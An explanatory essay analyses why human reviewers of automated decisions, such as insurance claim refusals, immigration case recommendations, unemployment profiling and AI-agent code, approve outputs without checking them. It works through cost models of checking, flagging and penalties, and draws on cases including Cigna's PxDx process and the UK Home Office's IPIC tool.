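# Incentives for people who review automated decisions: rewarding caught errors and penalising missed ones

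## What reviewers of automated decisions do and how they are judged

A reviewer of automated decisions must approve or reject what an automated system has decided, before or after the decision takes effect. Insurers employ reviewers to check claims that software has paid or refused, banks to check loan scores, and software companies to check code written by an AI agent (a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself). Laws and company policies usually call this human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, an established criterion or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Employers can rarely observe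 this reduction in harm directly, so they have to judge reviewers by what they can see, such as the number of cases closed and complaints received.

For example, an employee of an insurance company might review 100 decisions each working day that software has made about whether to pay or refuse claims. She can approve a decision, which sends it to the claimant unchanged, or flag it, which means rejecting it, changing it or sending it back. In some cases the software has wrongly decided to refuse a claim that the policy covers or to pay one that it doesn't, but these errors aren't marked on her screen.

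Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain it. The claims reviewer only corrects single outputs, which is a narrow part of oversight. When she spots a wrong refusal, she spares one claimant, but the software may well repeat the error unless somebody else collects her flags and acts on them.

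Every review ends in one of four ways.

| Automated decision | Reviewer | Result | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approves | Correct approval | Nobody |
| Right | Flags | False flag | The colleague who has to look at the claim again, and the claimant, who waits longer |
| Wrong | Approves | Miss | The claimant, if the error was a refusal and she disputes it; often nobody, if the error was a payment |
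| Wrong | Flags | Catch | The reviewer and whoever corrects the file |

If a reviewer misses an error in a refused claim, the claimant may complain, which leaves a record with a date, a file number and the name of the reviewer who approved the refusal. Catching the error leaves only a claimant who received the right decision and doesn't know there was ever a wrong one. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) is about process improvement in companies, but its title fits the claims reviewer's position fairly well.

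Many missed errors also stay hidden. A claimant who was wrongly refused may assume that the insurer knows its own policy, and one who was overpaid has little reason to complain. Complaints are therefore a small sample of the missed errors, and wrong refusals are over-represented among them.

Flags are also hard to judge. When the reviewer first flags a decision, a correct catch looks the same as a false flag. To tell them apart, somebody has to work out what the right decision was, and the insurer may not want to spend the time. The delay caused by the flag, however, is visible immediately. Unless the insurer makes a deliberate effort to confirm catches, a manager mostly sees this reviewer's delays and failures.

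### Why effort is hard to observe

Suppose one reviewer spends ten minutes reading the policy and comparing it with the medical invoice before she approves a refusal. A colleague approves an identical refusal after two seconds. Both approvals are recorded the same way, with a name and a date.

The insurer could log how long each file stays open, which would expose the two-second approvals but not much more. A file can stay open while the reviewer answers her email, and a simple claim may need only twenty seconds. She also couldn't spend ten minutes on every claim. A hundred claims at that pace would take nearly 17 hours, and an eight-hour day leaves less than five minutes for each. She therefore has to approve some claims quickly, and the insurer can't easily tell which of those approvals were sensible.

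Her flag rate doesn't show how carefully she checks claims either. If she flags two claims in a day, the software may have made two errors and she found both, or it may have made ten and she hardly looked.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal pays an agent to do work, and the agent chooses how much effort to put in, which the principal cannot see. ("Agent" here means a person who acts for another, not an AI agent.) The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper on the economics prize for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, traces the problem to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect measurement. Its example is motor insurance. If drivers were equally careful whether or not they bore the cost of an accident, full cover would cause no trouble. If the insurer could see every careless act, it could cover all accidents except those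 caused by carelessness. In the claims queue, the insurance company is the principal and the reviewer is the agent. The company wants her to catch wrong decisions, but reading files is tedious for her, and the company sees little of her work besides her clicks.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses the same structure to model people who correct an AI's output. A principal assigns tasks, and each person chooses how much effort to make, from none to full. People prefer to make less effort, but more effort raises their chance of noticing and correcting an error when the AI has made one. The laziest strategy is to submit the AI's answer unchanged. When the AI is right, a diligent person should submit that answer too, so the more accurate the AI is, the fewer the cases in which effort changes the submitted answer.

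Contract theory offers some guidance here, but it is conflicting. Holmström and Steven Shavell showed independently in 1979 that an optimal contract ties pay to every outcome that could carry information about what the agent did. Complaints carry some information, but they also depend heavily on luck. A reviewer can skip every check on a day when the software happens to make no errors, while a careful colleague approves one well-disguised mistake and gets complaints about it for months. A related result is that the harder effort is to observe, the less pay should depend on performance. For claims review, that suggests a fixed salary, which by itself gives the reviewer no reason to read the file.

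Holmström and Paul Milgrom extended the theory in 1991 to jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. The Academy's example is a teacher who may neglect creativity and independent thinking if their salary depends on test scores. Similarly, an insurer that rewards claims reviewers for the number of files they close per hour should expect them to take less care over each file, because care is harder to measure.

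The model may not describe every reviewer. The Academy notes that no incentive would be necessary if an employee always acted in both parties' interest, and some reviewers presumably check because they care about the claimant or take pride in the work. How well these motives last through a hundred files a day is an empirical question, and an insurer that relies on them has no simple way to tell whether they have disappeared.

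### Automation bias and the reasoned choice not to check

Hidden effort explains how a reviewer could get away with approving files unread, but not why she would. A psychologist would probably suspect automation bias, and an economist would suspect that she has decided reading them isn't worth the effort.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong instruction or recommendation, as when the claims reviewer approves a refusal that the policy plainly rules out. An omission error occurs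 when a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning of it, as when the insurer's software, which normally marks suspicious invoices, fails to mark a forged one and the reviewer therefore assumes it is genuine.

Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation and medicine, long before current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that it persists in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. People may overlook cues that would have revealed an error, or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. *Check the box!*, which deals with AI in personnel selection, points out that a reviewer who accepts recommendations without looking at the data does not meet a legal requirement for human control.

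From the outside, a reasoned choice not to check looks the same as a biased failure to check. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025), an engineering text on telecoms networks, distinguishes a rational agent, which verifies an output only if the expected reduction in loss outweighs the resources it uses, from a biased one, which skips verification without making that comparison. But the claims reviewer weighs her own loss, which may be much smaller than the claimant's or the insurer's. She can therefore be rational and still approve, without reading them, decisions that everyone else would want her to read.

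*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a person who can either accept an AI's advice or put in the effort to decide independently. She gains from a correct outcome and loses from an incorrect one. In the model, she departs from the advice only if her own judgement is more accurate than the AI's by a large enough margin, which grows with the effort required and shrinks as the stakes rise. If her advantage is smaller than that, she accepts the advice even though her own decision would have been more accurate, and she does so even if she doesn't place too much trust in the AI.

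There is some evidence that experienced people make such trade-offs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use AI agents to write software, and found that they opt for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Most of the 17 had years of programming experience and used agents daily, so ignorance of the tools is an unlikely explanation. The sample is small, though, and 12 of the participants worked for the researchers' employer. They were also supervising agents on their own projects, where they have to deal with bad results themselves. The claims reviewer will never meet the claimant, so if anything she has stronger reasons to cut corners.

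The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several measures against uncritical agreement: reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, they give written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, their workload leaves time to think, and somebody audits a sample of their agreements. Most of these change how a reviewer thinks about a file. But if the claims reviewer has concluded that reading files isn't worth the effort, requiring a reason for agreement will probably lead her to paste the same sentence a hundred times a day. She needs different incentives, and the audit comes closest to providing them, as long as its findings have consequences.

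*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that studies have linked commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, to looking at less of the information that could verify the advice, as one would expect if people skipped checks. But other studies found that some people followed wrong advice even after looking at the relevant information. A bonus for catching errors might persuade such a reviewer to open the file, but she would still agree with the software after reading it.

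Real reviewers probably can't be divided cleanly into those who are biased and those who are calculating. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency about automation occurs when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. If a claims reviewer who also answers the telephone neglects her queue, for example, it is hard to say whether this is a lapse or a sensible way to divide her day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also point to anchoring, where people agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own.

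Relying on automation can also begin as a choice and become a habit. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and pressure from above make it rational for officials to rely on automation. He also reports from his own experiments that people who had come to rely on direct answers from a system later failed to detect even obvious errors. If that carries over to insurance, a reviewer who starts skipping checks for good reasons may no longer be much good at checking after a year, and better pay at that point would not quickly restore the skill.

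### Whether blame makes reviewers careless

The insurer, and anyone else who runs such a queue, needs to know when a reviewer will approve a decision without checking it, and how pay, measurement, blame and employment could make checking worth her effort. A common explanation for rubber-stamping is that reviewers gain nothing from catching an error and take the blame for missing one.

Only half of that diagnosis is obviously right. Not rewarding catches does remove a reason to check, but the threat of blame should supply one. People who expect trouble over their mistakes often take more care, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. A reviewer who fears blame can also protect herself without checking, by flagging every claim that looks remotely doubtful. The insurer then has a backlog of false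 flags instead of claims approved unread.

If reviewers are blamed for missed errors but still approve decisions quickly, there must be some other reason. Perhaps misses come to light so rarely that reviewers hardly worry about blame, or flagging a decision leads to so much argument and paperwork that they prefer the risk. It's also possible that a careful reading wouldn't have revealed the error. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Reviewers in that position have little to gain from reading more closely, however severe the penalty.

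## Listing what a reviewer gains and loses under the present rules

An employer that wants reviewers to check more carefully should first find out what they gain and lose under the present rules. Otherwise it may raise the penalty for missed errors when the real obstacle is a form that takes ten minutes to fill in.

The inventory starts from the four results of a review: correct approval, false flag, miss and catch. For each result, the employer writes down the effect on the reviewer's pay, quota, time, standing with her supervisor and risk of discipline. A first version can come from the written rules, such as the employment contract, the bonus scheme, the work instructions and the disciplinary policy. Suppose the claims reviewer earns a fixed salary and has to deal with 100 files a day. A check takes her four minutes on average, and the form for a flag takes another ten. Her inventory might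 look like this:

| Result | Pay | Quota | Time | Standing with supervisor | Risk of discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | No effect | One file | Seconds if unread, four minutes with a check | No effect | None |
| False flag | No effect | One file | Ten minutes, plus any check | Suffers if the colleague who has to redo the file complains | Low, unless it happens often |
| Miss | No effect | One file | Seconds if unread, four minutes with a check | Suffers if the claimant complains | A warning, if the complaint leads back to her |
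| Catch | No effect | One file | Ten minutes, plus any check | Usually no effect, because nobody confirms the catch | None |

The reviewer can only approve or flag, without knowing whether the software was right, so she can't choose between these four rows. Approving takes her less time than flagging in either case, so on the day itself she is always better off approving. The only entries that give her a reason to take care are the consequences of a miss, which come months later, if at all.

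Written rules leave out a lot. A policy may encourage reviewers to speak up while their supervisor discourages it in practice. The next step is therefore to ask the reviewers, preferably without their supervisor in the room. Questions about particular events will probably get better answers than questions about attitudes. Reviewers can be asked when they last flagged a decision, how long it took, who rang them about it, and what happened to the last colleague who missed an error. Dan Leiva, a consultant interviewed in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that reviewers must be able to stop a decision without penalty, because otherwise nobody will do it.

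Reviewers may also misremember or have reasons to exaggerate their workload, so the employer should compare both accounts with logs of how long approved and flagged files took, how often a supervisor reversed a flag, whether reviewers fell behind on days with many flags, and how many discovered misses led to a warning. If the policy threatens dismissal for a miss but nobody has even been warned in five years, reviewers probably know that the threat isn't enforced.

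### Throughput targets

Checking 100 files at four minutes each takes 400 minutes of the claims reviewer's 480-minute day. The remaining 80 minutes are enough for eight flags at ten minutes each. If the software makes ten errors one day and she catches them all, she needs 500 minutes, so she has to work late, miss her quota or approve some files unread. The quota is therefore hardest for her to meet when the software makes the most errors. A colleague who approves everything unread finishes the same 100 files in a few minutes. This difference exists even if the insurer pays no bonus for approvals.

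It could remove part of the problem by counting each flag as three and a half files, since a check and a form together take as long as three and a half checks. Flagging would then no longer put her behind on the quota, but the credit would give her no reason to read the files, because she would still save four minutes by skipping a check.

The best-known example of rapid review comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Patrick Rucker and colleagues at the investigative news organisation ProPublica described it in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the refusal. Signing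 counts as an approval in the table above because the doctor lets the system's decision stand.

According to internal documents seen by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending four minutes on each would have taken her about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

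Each medical director also received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica doesn't report any bonus, formal target or penalty attached to the scorecard, so we can only guess how it affected the doctors. Still, they could have inferred from it that their managers cared about the number of cases cleared.

It is also unclear what a doctor stood to lose by disagreeing with a refusal. Ordinarily, a nurse screens a claim before a medical director reviews it, and former executives said a refusal handled this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests on the PxDx list cost about the same, and Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay for some of them than to review the claims. A doctor who insisted on opening the files would have removed the saving PxDx was meant to bring. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the system, said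 manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

The doctors had little reason to expect that their misses would be discovered. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. If patients appeal against wrong refusals no more often than against right ones, appeals can reveal at most one miss in 20. Overturning a refusal can also take more persistence than most patients have. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, wanted Cigna to pay for a $350 blood test. Two Cigna doctors turned him down before an outside reviewer decided in his favour, seven months after the test.

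Some of this may overstate the problem. ProPublica later reported on a letter to Cigna from Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, which said that patients won about 80% of appeals against certain refusals of prior authorisation. In prior authorisation the insurer decides before treatment, whereas PxDx deals with bills for treatment already given. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about refusals that nobody contested.

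Cigna disputes ProPublica's account. It told the reporters that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, but gives no figure of its own, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a class action by patients against the company in California. It says there that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they signed.

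The litigation has so far settled more about the patients' contracts than about the doctors' work. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let some of the patients' claims go ahead and dismissed others (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients' plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could make this decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But on a motion to dismiss, a court decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. The judge also accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the plaintiffs had never had a claim refused through PxDx.

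By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun to question its staff under oath. The court had set the trial for November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people. For now, the 1.2-second figure rests on internal documents cited by journalists, and Cigna contests it.

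Bankers have similar worries about speed. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by misaligned incentives with 27%. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, linked the two, arguing that people whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI. The survey covers bankers' concerns and doesn't measure how reviewers behave.

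### Asking for reasons only when the reviewer disagrees

Even without a target, an employer can make approval less work than rejection by requiring an explanation only for rejections. The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should consider next and what action to take. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials and other documents about IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain a decision to reject a recommendation but not a decision to accept one.

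Privacy International also objects that officials can change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. It sees both features as pressure to accept, but this is less obvious for the time limits. An official who can still undo a rejection takes a smaller risk by rejecting, which should make her more willing to do it. However, an official with a backlog may prefer to accept because that settles the matter sooner.

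The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects" and that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations (quoted in the ICO's *Decision notice*, 2024). That may well be true, but if rejecting a recommendation takes longer than accepting it, a target for the number of cases completed would have much the same effect as a target for acceptances. Privacy International's article refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs" but gives no figures for them, or for the number of recommendations, the time officials spend on each or the share they reject.

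According to the Home Office's description of the workflow, accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because the official still has to enter it in the main casework system. Accepting therefore involves some work, perhaps more than typing a sentence of explanation. We would need the logs to tell which choice is quicker. The inventory should count the work each choice involves until the official has finished with the case, because the number of clicks on the first screen can be misleading.

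The one-sided rule is defensible because the people who maintain the tool can learn from an explanation why a recommendation was wrong, while they have nothing to repair after a correct one. But writing the explanation takes the official's time and gives her supervisor a text to dispute. An official who accepts a recommendation leaves no comparable record. The Home Office could keep most of the information and reduce the burden on officials by letting them choose from a short list of reasons. It could also ask for a written explanation of a random sample of both acceptances and rejections.

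Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about how far any of this affects real decisions. Privacy International points to training materials that mention deportations and the conditions of immigration bail. The Home Office replies that IPIC only helps officials decide which case to work on next. The ICO accepted this explanation, but in a decision about which documents the Home Office could withhold, not about whether officials review recommendations properly. According to a statement that Privacy International published on behalf of lawyers for affected migrants, officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons. This is consistent with a rule that doesn't require reasons for accepting, but it doesn't show whether the officials had thought about the case.

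In August 2025, Privacy International filed its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* with the ICO. According to Computer Weekly, the 94-page complaint alleges that "design nudges" lead officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The rule about explanations comes from Home Office documents, so the evidence for it is fairly strong, but the claim that it makes officials careless is a plausible inference.

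### Disagreeing with a score that nobody explains

Polish job centres gave their clerks a different reason to leave the computer's answer alone. According to GISWatch, a yearly series of reports on digital rights, the centres used a computer system between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk conducted an interview on the computer, the system scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that the system covered every registered unemployed person in the country. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third had the poorest chances of getting help.

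Clerks had to fit each person's situation into fixed answers. HIIG mentions a question about the main obstacle to returning to work, which sounded open-ended but had 22 set answers. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that the rules of selection were hidden in the algorithm, and that the authorities justified keeping them secret. A clerk who thought a single mother belonged in a different profile could describe her circumstances but couldn't point to the step where the calculation had gone wrong, which made the decision harder to flag.

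Commentators often cite the Polish clerks as reviewers who rarely changed the computer's result, but many of their employers didn't trust it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* summarises a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These answers came from job centres, not individual clerks, and a person can dislike a system while agreeing with most of its results. Still, the answers make it hard to assume that clerks trusted the system every time they left a profile unchanged.

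The clerks also had influence that a count of changed profiles wouldn't show. They conducted the interviews, so a clerk who foresaw a bad result could have chosen a different answer from the list. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, a study of how these clerks supervised the algorithm, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) argue that earlier research paid too much attention to people's cognitive limits. They trace the clerks' behaviour to policy, the organisation of the job centre, professional norms and the technology. An employer can change most of these, which is one reason to do the inventory before sending reviewers on a course about automation bias.

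### Approving the work of software agents

A reviewer without a formal quota may still find that checking takes too much time and effort. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed use AI agents partly because agents write code quickly, and reading that code uses up some of the time saved. The developers also found agent-written code difficult to review. Running the tests is much quicker than reading the code, which helps to explain why some of them accepted a passed test as a guarantee. The interviews show that pressure to approve can come from the work itself, even without a supervisor who counts files. But interviews with 17 people can't establish how many changes developers approve in a week, how long they take over each or how many they send back.

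Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker a hypothetical example in which an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. Hall expects commercial pressure to advertise the three minutes and keep quiet about the 11 hours. If a company doesn't count checking time as part of the cost of using the agent, a careful reviewer will look slow. The "time" column of the inventory should therefore include work that nobody currently logs.

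How much work a flag creates also depends on when the reviewer raises it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers oversee agents at four points: they set limits before giving the agent a task, plan the task with it, watch it as it works and review the result. Correcting a plan may take one sentence, while rejecting the finished code can mean a new attempt, another round of tests and a second review. A developer who finds a flaw at the end is therefore more tempted to let it pass, particularly if the code appears to work.

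### Reading a low flag rate

Looking for reviewers who almost never flag anything can't replace this inventory, because a low flag rate may only mean that the system is accurate. If 999 of every 1,000 refusals on Cigna's list were correct under the patients' plans, a doctor who read every file would still sign 999 of them. Cigna's defence is roughly that PxDx picks out claims the company has a right to refuse. The available figures aren't enough to test this, because the spreadsheet behind ProPublica's article counts the refusals that doctors signed but not those they sent back.

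The flag rate can also be low because reviewers did their work earlier. A developer who corrected the agent's plan has less to reject at the end, and a Polish clerk who chose the interview answers carefully may have had no reason to change the profile. An employer who ranked reviewers by how often they flagged something at the last step would rank both as careless.

Time per file is somewhat more informative. Nobody can compare an invoice with a policy in 1.2 seconds, so if the Cigna figure is right, the doctors didn't check the files. They may still have let few errors through if the list was accurate.

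The employer needs to know how often the system is wrong, independently of what reviewers flag. According to the ICO's notice, the Home Office told the person who made the information request that it examines a random sample of data from IPIC's features and rules every year. Such a sample can reveal faulty recommendations but doesn't show whether officials would have noticed them. To test this, an employer can plant errors in the queue and see how many the reviewers catch.

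## Calculating when approving without checking pays

An employer that has listed what its reviewers gain and lose can assign a number to each gain and loss, then work out which choice is best for a reviewer. Suppose the claims reviewer gets no reward for catching an error and picks the option with the smallest average loss. She can approve each file unread, check it and flag any error she notices, or flag it unread. The figures below are invented for illustration.

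### What each option costs the reviewer

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Error rate: the share of the software's decisions that are wrong | 2% |
| d | Detection rate: the chance that she notices the error if she checks a wrong decision | 80% |
| c | What a check costs her | $1 |
| h | What a flag costs her | $7.50 |
| s | Discovery probability: the chance that a miss comes to light and somebody traces it to her | Varies |
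| F | Miss penalty: what she loses when that happens | Varies |

If she earns $15 an hour, a four-minute check costs her $1. The ten-minute form for a flag costs $2.50, and the other $5 represents the delay to her remaining files and the argument with whoever has to redo the claim.

Approving a file unread costs her nothing at the time. But the software is wrong in a share p of cases, and each error she misses costs her a penalty F with probability s, so her expected cost per file is p·s·F. If she is penalised $300 for one miss in ten, for example, the expected penalty per miss, s·F, is $30.

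A check costs her c whether or not the file contains an error. In a share p·d of files, she finds an error and pays h to flag it. In a share p·(1−d), she misses the error and faces the expected penalty, s·F. Checking therefore costs c + p·(1−d)·s·F + p·d·h per file, which comes to $1.12 plus 0.4% of the expected penalty per miss. This assumes she never mistakes a right decision for a wrong one. Flagging everything costs h, or $7.50 per file, and rules out misses.

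| Expected penalty per miss (s·F) | Approve unread | Check | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.40 | $1.20 | $7.50 |
| $70 | $1.40 | $1.40 | $7.50 |
| $500 | $10.00 | $3.12 | $7.50 |
| $1,595 | $31.90 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| $3,000 | $60.00 | $13.12 | $7.50 |

She approves everything unread when the expected penalty per miss is below $70, checks the decisions when it is between $70 and about $1,595, and flags everything when it is higher.

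The $70 is what it costs her to find and flag one error. With these figures, she finds 1.6 errors in every 100 files she checks, so she has to read 62.5 files, at $1 each, for every error she finds. Flagging it costs another $7.50. Checking is cheaper than approving unread only if avoiding a miss is worth more than $70 to her, or in general if s·F is greater than c/(p·d) + h.

The upper limit exists because even a careful reviewer overlooks one wrong decision in five. When s·F exceeds (h − c − p·d·h) / (p·(1−d)), which is $6.38 / 0.004 = $1,595, flagging every file at $7.50 each costs her less than checking them and risking penalties for the errors she misses.

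These are expected penalties. The actual penalty has to be much larger because most misses are never traced back to the reviewer. If s is 10%, F must exceed $700 for her to check anything, which is more than a week's wages for each discovered miss. If only one miss in 20 were discovered, as Cigna's estimate of the appeal rate would suggest, F would have to exceed $1,400.

If the software improves and only 0.2% of its decisions are wrong, she has to read 625 files to find an error. The expected penalty needed to make her check rises to about $632. If s is 10%, the penalty itself must be about $6,325, or more than ten weeks' wages.

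### What blame achieves by itself

People who are blamed for misses and get nothing for catches might still approve quickly because the expected penalty on any one file is only p·s·F, which can be tiny even when F is large. A reviewer approves files without reading them if errors are rare, if misses are seldom traced to her, or if the penalty is small when they are.

Raising the penalty may also have no effect on checking until it passes a threshold. With s at 10%, an insurer that doubles the penalty from $300 to $600 leaves the reviewer worse off without changing her choice. She opens the files only once the penalty exceeds $700. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, reach a related conclusion about legal liability for harm caused by AI. In their model, making the operators of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it induces them to monitor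 the system.

If the penalty is very heavy, the reviewer protects herself by flagging files. But no manager would put up with her flagging all 100 files a day, and each flag would probably cause her more trouble as colleagues lost patience. In practice, she would flag only the files that look doubtful and approve the rest.

Blame alone therefore works only between these extremes, and other features of the job can narrow the range. If checking one file costs her more than d·h·(1−p), or $5.88 in the example, she never checks. As the penalty rises, she switches directly from approving everything to flagging everything. At $15 an hour, $5.88 pays for about 24 minutes, and checking a long contract or a large change to a program could easily take longer.

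Making flags cheaper can also lead the reviewer to flag everything instead of checking. Suppose the insurer removes the delays and arguments, so that a flag costs only the $2.50 of form-filling. The expected penalty at which she starts checking falls from $70 to $65, but the level at which she flags everything falls from about $1,595 to $365. If s·F were $500, she would have checked before the change but would now flag everything. An insurer that makes flags cheaper should therefore review its penalties at the same time.

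Keeping the cost of raising a flag low is still worthwhile, because a reviewer may not report even an error she has noticed if the cost is too high. She loses by reporting it if s·F is less than h. With s at 10% and h at $7.50, this happens whenever a discovered miss costs her less than $75. If the only penalty is a manager's mild disappointment, she may approve a refusal she knows is wrong.

### The contracting paradox

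*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues that as an AI system becomes more reliable, more of a person's checking goes into output that was already right, and an organisation has to pay more for consistent vigilance, according to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal. The organisation may decide against human review because of the price of motivating people, even when review would be the best arrangement if it had to pay only for the effort. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that this price "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

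Bastani and Cachon derive three ways a rational manager might respond: limiting or delaying the use of advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

The claims example shows how deliberately choosing worse software could make sense. Suppose the expected penalty per miss is fixed at $100. With an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checks every file and overlooks a fifth of the errors, so 0.4% of files are still wrong after her review. Now the insurer buys better software with an error rate of 1%. Checking would be worthwhile for her only if the expected penalty were at least $132.50, so she stops. Claimants then receive wrong decisions on 1% of files, two and a half times as many as before, even though the software makes half as many errors.

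But if the new software is wrong in 0.2% of cases, claimants are better off than they were with the old software and a careful reviewer, even though nobody checks the decisions. If the reviewer used to catch 80% of errors and now catches none, claimants are worse off only if the new error rate is more than a fifth of the old one. An insurer should therefore worry more about modest improvements to software that still needs review than about very large ones.

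Relying on the software entirely can also be sensible. At an error rate of 0.2%, catching one error costs $625 in checking. If a wrong decision does less than $625 of damage on average, including harm to the claimant, it would be better to drop the review and spend the money on something else, such as handling complaints faster. But the insurer may count only its own losses, and the law may require a person to decide. Knowledge at Wharton warns that companies that require human review without reconsidering pay and accountability may create an illusion of control.

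An alternative is to make errors easier to anticipate. Knowledge at Wharton argues that organisations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak spots. Suppose 20 of the reviewer's 100 daily files concern a type of treatment on which the software is wrong 9% of the time, and it is wrong 0.25% of the time on the other 80. The overall error rate is still 2%. If she can't tell the two types apart, it takes an expected penalty of $70 to make her check. If she can, about $21 is enough to make her check the 20 risky files. Checking those takes her 80 minutes and catches about 1.4 of the day's two errors.

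Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier, for example with better screens or AI tools that help people audit other AI's output. If a check took two minutes instead of four and she still noticed 80% of the errors, the $70 would fall to about $39. Alex Moehring of Purdue University, who took part in the same discussion, suggests fully automating decisions where the AI's confidence is high and sending people the harder ones.

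Other theoretical work supports the general point using different models. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Guan and colleagues, in which the machine that is most accurate on its own doesn't necessarily give the best results once people respond to it.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study a worker who can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI, and who decides how carefully to verify the AI's output. Her gain from verifying has much the same form as in the claims example: the AI's error rate, times her chance of detecting an error, times what she gains by correcting it, minus the cost of verifying. They find that an arbitrarily small difference in verification ability can switch a worker from verifying to delegating without checking. They also find that a more capable AI can reduce some workers' value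 to their employer, even though each worker acts rationally and has no bias towards the AI.

In the claims example, the same jump occurs at an expected penalty of $70. A reviewer who notices 81% of errors would check every file, while a colleague who notices 79% would read none. Real people would probably both read some files, but an employer shouldn't assume that reviewers' care will decline gradually as the software improves, leaving time to react.

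### Paying for correct results

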